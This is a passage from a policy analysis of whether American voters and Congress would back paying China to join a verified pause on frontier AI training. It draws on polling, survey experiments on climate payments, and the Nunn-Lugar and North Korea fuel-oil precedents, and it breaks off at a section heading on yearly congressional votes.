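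The conservative think tank American Compass found a similar combination before the Beijing summit in May. Of its 1,000 respondents, 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal that increased economic cooperation, while 12% wanted him to take a hard line. The think tank classed 39% of Americans as "China hawks", people who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even among the hawks, 55% preferred more cooperation and 24% preferred more separation.

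That finding is favorable for a trade concession, but it is weaker evidence of support for cash payments. "Economic cooperation" implies that both countries will earn something, and a transfer from the Treasury lacks that appeal. In the same survey, 70% said that helping Chinese companies can also help China's military, so most of the public already seems to accept the fungibility objection.

Offering rivals AI technology instead of money would be even less popular. In the YouGov survey, 53% said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies and 10% said they should, while 39% supported sharing medical research.

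Views of China can change quickly. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) shows that 61% called China an enemy in March and 47% did in mid-May, around the time of the summit. A successful summit could therefore make a payment easier to defend. But a bill might take months to pass, and one spy balloon could undo the improvement. (A Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, and the secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing because of it.)

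Republicans and Democrats disagree about how to deal with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025), a think tank, found in July 2025 that a majority of Americans favoured cooperation with China, though Republicans still focused on limiting its rise. China Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, gives the Council's overall figures as 53% for cooperation and 44% for limiting China's power. In a poll reported by Michigan Public (2026) in May, three-quarters of Republicans wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods and 83% of Democrats opposed them. Six in ten Republicans wanted less trade with China even if prices rose. Many Democrats would therefore welcome a tariff cut even without a pause in return, while most Republicans would see the cut as a concession on top of the pause.

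In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% chose stopping or slowing down AI, and in the YouGov survey 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy. If both figures describe the same public, at least 31% of Americans hold both views (77 + 54 − 100 = 31). If the two opinions were unrelated, about 42% would hold both. People who hold both views support the aim of a pause but have an obvious reason to reject paying China to join one. No one knows how many of them would reject it.

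### Foreign aid

Foreign aid is unpopular partly because people greatly overestimate how much the country spends on it. In an early 2025 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took up 26% of the federal budget. The true share is around 1%. At first 58% said the country spent too much on aid, but after hearing the real figure 34% did.

A correction like KFF's would only slightly increase support for a payment to China. The $10 billion in the earlier example is about one-seventh of 1% of yearly federal spending, and a voter who learned that might stop worrying about the cost. But it wouldn't change the mind of someone who objects to giving China money at all. Even after KFF's correction, a third of the public thought 1% was too much to spend on aid, and most of that money went to poor countries and allies.

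Opponents could also reply, truthfully, that the payment is three times Israel's yearly military grant.

Americans may also be growing less willing to spend abroad. In June, the Reagan Institute (2026) found that 57% of Americans thought involvement in international events mostly benefited the United States, down from 66% a year earlier. The share is now back to its May 2024 level, so the drop may be a return to normal after an unusually high result in 2025.

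### A question that would test the payment

A useful poll would have to describe a mutual pause clearly enough that people did not hear a unilateral one. It would also have to measure the payment's effect separately from the pause's. One possible wording is:

> The United States and China are considering an agreement to stop training AI systems more powerful than today's best. Both countries would have to stop at the same time. Inspectors would visit data centers in both countries. If either country cheated, the other could resume training. China says it will sign only if the United States pays it $10 billion. The payments would end if China broke the agreement. Would you support or oppose the United States signing?

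The pollster would randomly assign people to read different versions of the question. One group's version would not mention money, and the difference between its support and support for the full version would show how much the payment lowers support. A second group would read about tariff cuts worth $10 billion to China instead of cash. A third would also be told that $10 billion is about one-seventh of 1% of federal spending, to test whether KFF's result holds here. A fourth would read about India instead of China, to distinguish opposition to paying any country from opposition to paying a rival.

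Each of the five versions would need about 385 people, or around 1,900 in total, to reliably detect a fall in support from 50% to 40%, so an ordinary poll of 1,000 would be too small. The poll should also check whether each person understood if China would have to stop, because people who get this wrong have given an opinion on a different policy.

### Experiments on paying other countries to cut emissions

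Climate agreements raise a similar problem, since rich countries may have to pay poorer ones to cut their emissions. Researchers have tested public support for such deals with conjoint experiments, in which respondents compare hypothetical agreements whose features vary at random. The researchers then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support.

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve ran the best-known of these survey experiments on climate agreements in 2013, with about 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They varied each agreement's cost to households, how countries divided the cost, how many countries took part, who monitored compliance and what penalty a violator paid. Cost affected support the most, but support also rose when more countries joined and when violators faced a small penalty. People preferred agreements in which countries paid in proportion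 to their emissions over those in which only rich countries paid.

Some of this is encouraging for an AI pause. The lowest cost in the experiment was about half a percent of national income, roughly 15 times a $10 billion payment, so the amount alone need not prevent a deal. China's membership would also make a pause far more effective, and the agreement can include inspections and penalties. But the division of costs looks bad, because Americans would be paying another large developer of the technology to stop causing the danger, which is close to the opposite of paying in proportion to emissions.

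In 2014, Robert Gampfer, Thomas Bernauer and Aya Kachi studied support for climate funding through conjoint experiments in the United States and Germany. Support increased when the recipient's government was efficient, when other donors shared the cost, and when donors and recipients made decisions together.

The result on efficient governments might reverse for a rival. Donors like an efficient recipient because it will not waste their money. But China's government is good at building things, including missiles, so American voters would worry about how much it could achieve with the money.

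A payment to China is also harder to justify by need than climate aid is. Voters may feel some duty to help a poor country that did little to cause climate change, but China is the world's second-largest economy and runs many of the most advanced AI models. Climate money can also go directly to a visible project such as a solar plant, while a general payment to Beijing would not be tied to one. A payment for retraining AI researchers or converting data centres might be easier to explain, although it would still free Chinese money for other uses.

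Allison Carnegie and Nikhar Gaikwad tested the effect of rivalry more directly, in experiments on trade in the United States and India published in 2022. People were more willing to trade with allies than with adversaries, partly because they feared an adversary would turn its economic gains into military strength. They would probably be at least as wary of a gift to an adversary, since their own country would receive no goods in return.

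### Deals that benefit the other side more

A deal that benefits Americans can still lose their support because another country gains too. In a 2017 survey experiment, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim varied whether a trade policy helped or hurt the United States and its trading partner. Americans preferred policies that helped Americans, but those who saw trade as a competition between countries liked a policy better when it helped the United States and hurt the partner than when it helped both.

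Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun reported in 2021 that Americans considered a trade agreement less fair, and supported it less, when the partner gained more than the United States, even though both countries gained.

In the earlier example, a payment of 30 lets China break even and leaves the United States 50 better off. The two would gain equally, 25 each, only if the payment rose to 55. A voter who cared about relative gains and believed these numbers should be happy with a payment of 30.

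The payment is the only one of these numbers anyone can see. The American gain is avoiding a catastrophe, and a voter who doubts the danger will value that at zero. That voter sees the United States lose 30 and give up its lead in AI while China receives 30. The voter would reject the deal out of ordinary self-interest, even without caring how much China gains relative to the United States. Polls showing alarm about AI matter here mainly because they suggest how many people would count the avoided catastrophe as a gain.

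Who proposes the deal also matters. In a 2019 experiment by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, Americans read about a president dealing with China over a dispute in the Arctic. A president known as a hawk lost less approval for being conciliatory than a dove did. A Republican president with a record of raising tariffs on China would therefore find it easier than most Democrats to win support for a payment, though Trump currently opposes slowing AI at all.

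### Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. AI as an issue was already helping them before the vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, showed Democrats leading 51% to 39% and found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

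It is unclear how far the election result is a mandate on AI. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but noted that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Members of Congress will have noticed that regulating AI is fairly safe politically, but the election gave them no evidence about whether paying China would be.

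The strongest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. In December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", Newsweek reported.

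Other sponsors want to regulate frontier AI without banning it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals: the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California; the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all three would leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to a pause because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

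None of these bills is law, and the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. The bills would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The published descriptions of the four proposals include no offer of money to China. Supporters have so far promised to control American companies, which is a popular promise, and they would have to defend a payment to China on other grounds.

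Members of Congress have already shown that they will reject the argument that AI rules help China. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Almost no senators thought it worth defending, though the margin exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

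Votes on China itself have been just as lopsided. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, with 146 Democrats in favour. Two months later it voted 415 to 0 for a bill telling the State Department to oppose China's treatment as a developing country in international organisations. Schiff, Trahan and Casar were in the House then, and none of them voted against it. The bill did not become law, but it is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to justify paying China on the grounds that its income is lower.

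The China hawks have also turned their attention to AI. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, by American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk. They want the government to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

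The two chairs will lose those posts in January, but both parties are concerned about Chinese AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware, and members of both parties have sponsored bills to restrict chip exports. A Democratic majority might be more open to a pause but not much friendlier to China.

### Where a payment would split the supporters of a pause

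Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed restricting both advanced AI and American cooperation with China on it. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to stop companies deploying advanced AI unless they took part in federal safety testing. Earlier that year Hawley had proposed banning trade in AI technology with China and prohibiting American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. He might vote for a verified halt that applied to China too, but it is very hard to imagine him voting to send China $10 billion for it.

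Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the United States should not start a new cold war with China, so he would probably be more open than most senators to bargaining with Beijing. But in 2000 he voted against giving China permanent normal trade relations because he thought American workers would suffer. A tariff cut, which might be the easiest concession for many Democrats to accept, could therefore be difficult for Sanders, the senator most committed to a ban. He might object less to cash, but he would have to explain why the money was going to Beijing and not to health care.

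Senators who want ordinary regulation, such as Schiff, can more easily oppose a payment to China. Their bills work without China's agreement, so they can support AI safety and vote against the payment without contradicting themselves. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute also favored regulation, preferring mandatory standards to a ban by three to one.

Even a popular pause could fail in the Senate if it lost a few supporters. Suppose 66 senators supported one, roughly matching the share of the public that wants a pause in the more favourable polls. If a payment drove away seven of them, about one in ten, 59 would remain, one short of the 60 needed to end debate. Hawley and the Republicans who share his views might make up those seven. The House would need only a simple majority, but every member would face voters within two years, probably while the payment was still being made.

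Trump's support could win back some Republicans, because voting for the payment would then mean supporting their own president. It would not win back all of them, since some Republicans criticised his 2026 memorandum with Iran, and China is a far stronger rival than Iran.

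## How Congress came to fund the dismantling of Soviet weapons

Congress has paid for a rival's disarmament before, though it refused at first. On 13 November 1991 the chairmen of the House and Senate armed services committees withdrew a $1 billion aid package for the Soviet Union because too many members opposed it. Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower plan to help the Soviets secure and destroy their weapons. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually known as Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors, operated in Russia for more than twenty years.

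### The package that failed

In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. Hardliners had attempted a coup in August, several republics were preparing to leave, and about 27,000 nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. President Mikhail Gorbachev had promised to destroy thousands of them and asked the West for help.

Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia and Representative Les Aspin of Wisconsin, both Democrats, put $1 billion into the annual defence authorization bill for humanitarian aid and dismantling weapons. They added it while the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the bill, so neither chamber had voted on it.

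The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* describes opposition from both parties. Conservative Republicans opposed the plan first, but Democratic leaders were also accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting problems at home, and the Democrat Harris Wofford had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania with that message. Colleagues told Nunn that their constituents wanted Congress to help Americans for a change. Bush's administration would say only that it had "no objection" to the plan, so members would have had to take the blame for an unpopular vote that the president had not asked for.

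### What changed in twelve days

Nunn expected to try again the following year, but he got a second chance much sooner, partly because Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, joined him in leading the effort. On 21 November they hosted a breakfast for 16 senators, and Harvard University researchers released a study of the Soviet arsenal the same day. Ashton Carter, who co-wrote the study, said the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year without American help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. Destroying the 15,000 weapons they wanted to eliminate would therefore take at least seven years, during which thieves might sell some abroad or a newly independent republic might decide to keep its share.

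Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* credits Carter and his colleagues with a significant role in persuading Nunn, Lugar and other senators. It leaves open whether their research shaped the details of the law or mainly convinced senators that the problem was urgent. The Soviets also argued for help themselves. Senator Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, said visiting Soviet scientists had convinced him that they needed technical and financial assistance.

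The new plan was smaller, at up to $500 million, and much narrower. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Senator Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, says the sponsors had dropped humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers, leaving only the destruction, transport, storage and safeguarding of weapons. They moved a proposed airlift of food and medicine into a separate amendment, so senators could support the weapons program without also voting for the airlift.

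All the money would come from the Defense Department. The amendment blocked spending unless the White House budget office counted it against the legal limit on defence spending, so it would not reduce the funds available for domestic programmes. The sponsors also wanted the work to use American technology and technicians as much as possible.

Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, was an important convert. He had opposed most foreign aid for years, but he supported this plan after Nunn agreed that the money would go through the normal appropriations process. He then sponsored an amendment urging negotiators on an emergency spending bill to provide the money at once. Byrd wanted his voters to know that he had not changed his mind about aid, and said, "I do not look upon this particular amendment as a foreign aid amendment." Nunn agreed and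 called it self-defence.

The amendment allowed the president to spend the money but did not require him to, so sceptical senators could leave the decision to Bush, and Bush had little reason to oppose the amendment. The Republican leader, Robert Dole, worried that Democrats would vote for the plan and then attack Bush for using it. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator, said Bush should not have to fear partisan criticism for spending the money. A president who paid China would need a similar promise from the other party and would probably not get one.

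All eight senators who voted no were Republicans, and six senators did not vote. One of those six, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, was among the Senate's best-known opponents of foreign aid, but he had co-sponsored the amendment and suggested one of its conditions on verification. The House accepted the plan as part of the final bill, which reduced the weapons money to $400 million, and Bush signed the bill on 12 December.

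The amount, purpose and sponsors all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the vote which change mattered most. The lower cost probably mattered least, since members who had objected to sending the Soviets anything while Americans were struggling could have said the same about $500 million. It mattered more that a senator could now tell voters the plan would destroy missiles aimed at them, and that Republicans were saying so too.

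### How the help reached Russia

Before a country could receive any aid, the president had to certify that it was "committed to" six things: spending substantial resources of its own on dismantlement; avoiding excessive military modernisation and not replacing the weapons it destroyed; keeping material from old warheads out of new ones; letting Americans verify the destruction; complying with arms control agreements; and respecting human rights.

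Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, asked the sponsors who would decide whether a country's spending was "substantial", and Lugar said the president would. Wallop thought the conditions were too vague to survive political pressure. Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, thought there should be no conditions. He compared them to refusing to show a man how to unload the gun he was pointing at you because the man had broken an earlier promise.

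Wallop was right that the wording was loose. The Clinton administration had doubts about Russia's compliance with agreements on chemical and biological weapons but certified Russia anyway, partly because of President Boris Yeltsin's assurances. The conditions did have some effect. The administration withdrew Belarus's certification for fiscal 1998 over human rights abuses, though Belarus was by then a minor recipient.

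The United States then needed an "umbrella agreement" with each country, covering matters such as customs and the legal immunity of American staff, followed by a separate agreement for each project. Russia signed its umbrella agreement in June 1992, but Ukraine did not sign until October 1993 and Kazakhstan until that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. The Pentagon also had to tell Congress at least 15 days before committing money to a project, a requirement that remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

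The Pentagon then hired American companies to supply the equipment and do the work. Early deliveries to Russia included secure containers, safer rail cars and armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit. Apart from research grants to weapons scientists, the recipients got goods and services and very little cash. This made theft harder and gave American companies an interest in continuing the programme, but it also slowed the work.

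### What Congress authorized and what the Pentagon spent

The table shows the programme's funding in millions of dollars, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. It excludes related programmes at the energy and state departments.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Authorized |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995, each year | 400 | 400 |
| 1996 | 371 | 300 |
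| 1997 | 328 | 365 |
| 1998 | 382 | 382 |
| 1999 | 440 | 440 |
| 2000 | 476 | 476 |
| 2001 | 458 | 443 |
| 2002 | 403 | 403 |
| 2003 | 417 | 417 |
| 2004 | 451 | 451 |

Funding totalled about $5.3 billion over 13 years, with only two noticeable cuts to a president's request. That is remarkably steady for a yearly programme in a rival's territory, and its sponsors deserve some of the credit. Nunn stayed in the Senate until 1997 and Lugar until 2013, and the Senate repeatedly restored money that the House had removed.

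But Russia did not necessarily receive aid in the year Congress authorized it. The Bush administration spent less than $30 million in the first year. After three years the government had spent about a tenth of the $1.2 billion available, and its authority to spend $329 million had expired. Spending was slow because Bush's officials had been reluctant to start, the agreements took years to negotiate, and the Pentagon was using its standard contracting rules.

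The pace improved under Clinton, but a large gap remained between planned and actual spending. By May 2003 the Pentagon had notified Congress of $4.27 billion in planned projects, legally committed $3.51 billion of that, and spent $2.86 billion, about two-thirds of the amount notified.

Delays like these would be much more damaging in an AI pause. Russia could leave a missile in its silo until American contractors arrived, but China would have to stop its largest training runs when the agreement began. If only a tenth of the promised help had come after three years, Beijing could reasonably say the United States had broken the deal.

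### What Congress refused to fund

In the programme's first few years, Congress let it expand well beyond weapons and pay for converting arms factories to civilian work, cleaning up old bases and building homes for retired officers. Defense Secretary William Perry explained that missile bases could not close without the housing, because laws in several former Soviet republics prevented the army from disbanding a unit until its retiring officers had somewhere to live.

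Many members still thought the money should house American veterans instead. After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they banned spending on officer housing, and a year later they extended the ban to defence conversion, job retraining and environmental clean-up. Congress made these restrictions permanent in the fiscal 2000 defence bill. But it kept funding science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, which gave weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran.

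The bans suggest that Congress would be reluctant to pay for retraining China's AI researchers or converting its data centres, even as an alternative to giving China cash. Congress refused to pay for similar work in Russia even when the Pentagon said the work helped to remove nuclear missiles. Supporters of such payments would have a better chance if they could argue, as the science centres' supporters did, that unemployed researchers might otherwise work for someone more dangerous.

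The longest fight was over a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, a Russian town whose depot held nearly half of the country's nerve-agent artillery shells. The House argued that old chemical weapons posed more danger to Russia's environment than to Americans. Congress refused to fund the plant's construction in fiscal 2000 and 2001. It then provided $50 million for 2002 but required the president to certify, among other things, that Russia had fully declared its chemical weapons.

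President George W. Bush would not certify that, and at first he had no power to waive the condition, so the project's money was frozen even though his administration had asked for it. Congress gave him temporary waiver authority in late 2002, and he used it on 10 January 2003. The funds became available on 19 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar, Hunter Lock Horns on Threat Reduction*. Lugar wanted a permanent waiver, but Congress preferred temporary ones, which gave the programme's critics another chance to object at each renewal. The plant began work in 2009, and by September 2011 Russia had destroyed more than 2,365 metric tons of nerve agent there.

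In the debates over the fiscal 1997 and 1998 defence bills, some House members also tried to tie the aid to Russia's wider conduct, including the war in Chechnya, missile sales to China and dealings with countries such as Iran and Cuba. They failed. Opponents said that about $400 million a year was too little to change Russian foreign policy, and that stopping the work would leave more weapons intact. Ron Dellums, a California Democrat, said that withholding the aid to punish Russia would hurt the United States.

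Supporters of a pause would likewise want to keep Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade disputes out of the payment conditions, but they could not argue that the sum was too small to give the United States leverage. Members of Congress would see a $10 billion payment as a lot of leverage and would want to use it.

### Whether the money helped Russia rearm

Wallop raised the most serious objection on the day of the 1991 vote. He said that paying for Soviet dismantlement would free Soviet money for other things, and that the Soviets were still building nuclear missiles. Representative Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, made the same complaint in the 1990s, when Russia was replacing some of the old missiles that Americans were paying to scrap. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Congress should stop the funding because it had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed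 resources for modernisation and the war in Chechnya.

This objection is strongest where the United States paid for work that Russia would have done anyway. The START I treaty already required Russia to eliminate many of its long-range weapons, and it had started before much American help arrived. Clinton's officials did not dispute that Russia could probably have afforded to comply without that help.

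Supporters usually replied that Russia received equipment and services instead of cash. That reply addresses the fear of embezzlement well, but it does not fully answer Wallop. If Russia had already set aside money for the work, equipment and services would free that money for other uses just as cash would.

The better reply is that without American money, Russia would have left much of the work undone, or done it slowly and badly. Supporters argued that if Russia had to choose, it would build the new missiles and leave the old ones in place. Lugar accepted in 1991 that the Soviets might eventually destroy the weapons at their own expense, but he thought it was worth paying to get them destroyed sooner. The new missiles were also less alarming than they sounded, because each carried one warhead, while many of the old ones carried several.

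The dispute comes down to a simple calculation:

money freed = aid × share of the work the recipient would have paid for itself

The aid freed money for Russia's military to the extent that Russia would otherwise have paid for the work itself. If it would have paid for a quarter, $400 million in aid freed $100 million. Nobody could measure that share, and Russia had a reason to understate it. One of Gorbachev's aides told American officials that the Soviets would need 40 years to dismantle their arsenal, but at the rate Carter gave, dismantling 27,000 weapons would have taken less than 14 years.

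The same calculation helps with the earlier example. China needed at least 30, but the United States could sensibly offer only about 27 because every dollar paid did two dollars of harm to American security. If the harm comes from the money freed, and a payment in equipment and services frees only a quarter of its value, each dollar paid does 50 cents of harm. The most the United States could sensibly offer then rises to about 53.

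Offering help that frees little of China's own money would not be enough to make the deal work. China would not have bought most of this help for itself, so it would value the help at less than it cost. It might want equipment costing 60 in place of 30 in cash. Russia valued the help it received because it wanted the old weapons gone and lacked the means to remove them quickly.

Paying in equipment and services did not prevent waste either. The United States spent $137 million on a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel, but Russia used nearly all of the fuel to launch spacecraft and told American officials only afterwards. Representative Duncan Hunter of California, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, cited this as proof of mismanagement, and the House added a requirement for American managers on site. Auditors had also found in 1995 that some scientists with American grants might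 still be employed by institutes doing weapons work. The MIRI team's idea of funding safer jobs for AI developers would face the same difficulty if the developers stayed at their old laboratories.

### What the programme destroyed and how it ended in Russia

By 2012 the programme had helped eliminate 768 land-based intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers across the former Soviet Union. It had also helped deactivate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lugar's office adds in the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program* that the science centres had engaged 58,000 former weapons scientists in peaceful work.

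These results can support a reply to the fungibility objection, because Americans could watch contractors cut up a missile or demolish a silo. But deactivating a warhead only means removing it from its missile, and Russia insisted on dismantling its warheads itself. The United States paid for a large storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, to hold the nuclear material from dismantled warheads. Russia began using it in 2006 without an agreement that would have let Americans confirm that the material came from warheads. Russia also kept Americans out of many sensitive nuclear sites for years.

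An AI pause would probably involve similar arguments about access. Inspectors can see that a data centre has shut down, much as they can see that a silo is empty. Checking what a working data centre is computing is more like checking the contents of a sealed warhead container, and it could expose secrets a government would want to protect.

The best evidence that the money helped comes from Ukraine, which had inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Ukraine promised in 1992 to give up the weapons, then began to question that promise and complain about the cost. Belarus and Kazakhstan raised similar concerns. All three returned their warheads to Russia after the Clinton administration promised to help pay for dismantling the missiles and bases. Most of the aid had not been spent by then, so the promise probably mattered more than the aid delivered. Ukraine also received other inducements,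 including security assurances that Russia broke in 2014, and it is impossible to separate their effects from those of the promised aid.

Russia had less reason to take part as it grew richer. In 2012 it said it would not renew the umbrella agreement, which expired in June 2013, and a narrower arrangement replaced it. Relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. That December Congress barred the programme from spending money in Russia after fiscal 2015 unless a law specifically authorized it. The restriction is still in the U.S. Code.

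### How far the precedent applies to China

The current law also has a section on China, which Congress added in 2016. It allows the programme to work there but requires the Pentagon to commit the money in half-yearly instalments. Before each instalment, Congress must receive a report on whether China has spread missile or nuclear technology and whether it has acted against Li Fangwei, a businessman whom American prosecutors indicted in 2014. The yearly ban on aid to Beijing does not cover the Pentagon's money, so a president seeking a legal way to pay China would probably start with this section. But the programme exists to deal with weapons of mass destruction, so Congress would almost certainly have to rewrite the law to include AI training runs, and it would have to provide far more money.

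In 1991 senators attached help for Moscow to a bill carrying out an arms control treaty. Recent defence bills give little reason to expect similar help for China. *NDAA Puts China ‘On Notice,’ Lawmaker Says* (Allen, 2025) reports that the fiscal 2026 bill restricted private American investment in China. Its sponsor, Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky, celebrated the end of Americans unknowingly bankrolling China's military.

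China today is also very different from the Soviet Union in 1991. Senators then heard that the Soviet economy might shrink by 30% that year, and they feared that hunger would bring down a government that wanted American friendship. Soviet leaders had asked for help with weapons they had come to see as dangerous to themselves. China is rich enough to pay for its own inspections and has not asked for help to stop training AI. Most American politicians in 1991 thought they were helping a former enemy recover, but most now see China as a rival that is still gaining strength.

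The sums also differ greatly. The first $400 million was about 0.14% of that year's $291 billion defence budget, while $10 billion would be about 1.1% of a $900 billion budget, eight times the share. The $10 billion is also nearly twice what Congress authorized for Nunn-Lugar in its first 13 years.

Byrd and others supported the plan partly because a smaller Soviet arsenal might let the United States cut its own defence spending. A pause offers no such saving, and American companies would have to stop some of their most valuable work. Its benefit would also be harder to show. Lugar could point to a destroyed missile that had been built to hit American cities, but a president defending a pause would have to argue that it had stopped China from building an AI system, and critics could say that China would have failed to build it anyway.

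Verification is the part of a pause that most resembles Nunn-Lugar. Congress might agree to pay American companies to install monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres, with the Pentagon in charge and no cash going to Beijing. That would be useful and perhaps fairly cheap, but it would only pay for checking that China had stopped, leaving China to bear the much larger cost of stopping.

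## Yearly votes on fuel oil for North Korea, 1995 to 2002

In the 1990s the United States also paid a hostile government to stop making material for nuclear weapons, which is closer to what an AI pause would require of China than the weapons dismantling that Nunn-Lugar funded. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for free fuel oil every year and a promise of two new nuclear power reactors. President Clinton's administration made the deal without Congress, but Congress had to vote on the oil money every year. The freeze lasted eight years, then collapsed in about three months.

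### Oil and reactors in return for a freeze

North Korea's one working reactor, at Yongbyon, could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one bomb. The country was also building two larger reactors. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, estimated that those two could have produced enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing for Congress (Niksch, 2002). North Korea agreed to stop work on all three reactors and on the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the freeze, American technicians would help seal 8,000 used fuel rods in canisters, and North Korea would eventually dismantle the reactors.

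The two replacements were light-water reactors, whose plutonium is harder to use in weapons, with a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, after a smaller amount in 1995. The oil officially replaced energy that North Korea was giving up, though satellite photographs reportedly showed no power lines running from the old reactors, so it is hard to see what electricity it was losing. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) explains that 500,000 tons was what one North Korean power station would burn in a year at full capacity, although the station ran at about 40%.

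Payments for an AI pause might also have to be based on a nominal loss. Nobody can measure what China would actually lose by stopping, so the two governments might find it easier to agree on a formula, such as the yearly cost of China's idle data centres.

### A deal without a treaty vote

The Clinton administration called the Agreed Framework a political understanding with no legal force. The State Department cited the preamble, which said the two governments had "decided" on the steps rather than "agreed" to them. Officials said they did not want a legal duty to supply North Korea with reactors. The choice also meant the Senate never voted on the deal. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) accepted that the deal was non-binding, but warned that such agreements can put pressure on Congress to pay for something it had little part in making.

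The United States, South Korea and Japan founded a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in March 1995 to handle delivery. KEDO signed a binding contract with North Korea that December to supply the reactors. Congress did not formally approve that contract or the agreement that created KEDO.

The day before the signing, Clinton wrote to the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, that if the planned arrangements failed, he would use the full powers of his office to provide the reactors and oil, subject to Congress's approval. Republicans won both chambers of Congress eighteen days after the signing.

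Skipping a congressional vote in 1994 saved time but left few members of Congress with any responsibility for the deal. Senator Craig Thomas, a Wyoming Republican, thought the deal was the best available and wanted it to work, but he complained to Gallucci at a 1998 hearing, "You did not bring it to us as a treaty." Gallucci replied that government lawyers used to correct him for even calling it an agreement (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998).

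### How the partners divided the cost

South Korea and Japan paid for most of the reactors, which KEDO expected to cost $4.6 billion. Under a November 1998 agreement, South Korea would contribute $3.22 billion, Japan $1 billion and the European Union $76 million, leaving about $300 million uncommitted. South Korea and Japan wanted the United States to contribute too. Gallucci told the hearing that he had asked Congress for reactor money and failed to get it.

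The United States took responsibility for the oil. In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year to KEDO and other countries to pay the rest. American diplomats then asked 37 countries for money. Kuwait refused several times, Greece gave $25,000 and Hungary gave $10,000. The European Union was the only other large donor.

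From 1995 to 2002, the United States paid $378 million of the $495 million that countries contributed for oil, or 76%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The US share rose from 45% in the first year to 98% in the last. South Korea and Japan gave nothing directly for oil, though Japan provided $19 million as security for KEDO's loans.

The promise was for a fixed amount of oil, so Congress was also exposed to changes in its price. Oil and shipping together cost $136 a ton in October 1996, under $86 in February 1999 and $123 in August 1999. At those prices, a year's supply cost from $43 million to $68 million. A promise to China of a set dollar amount would avoid this problem.

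### What Congress approved each year

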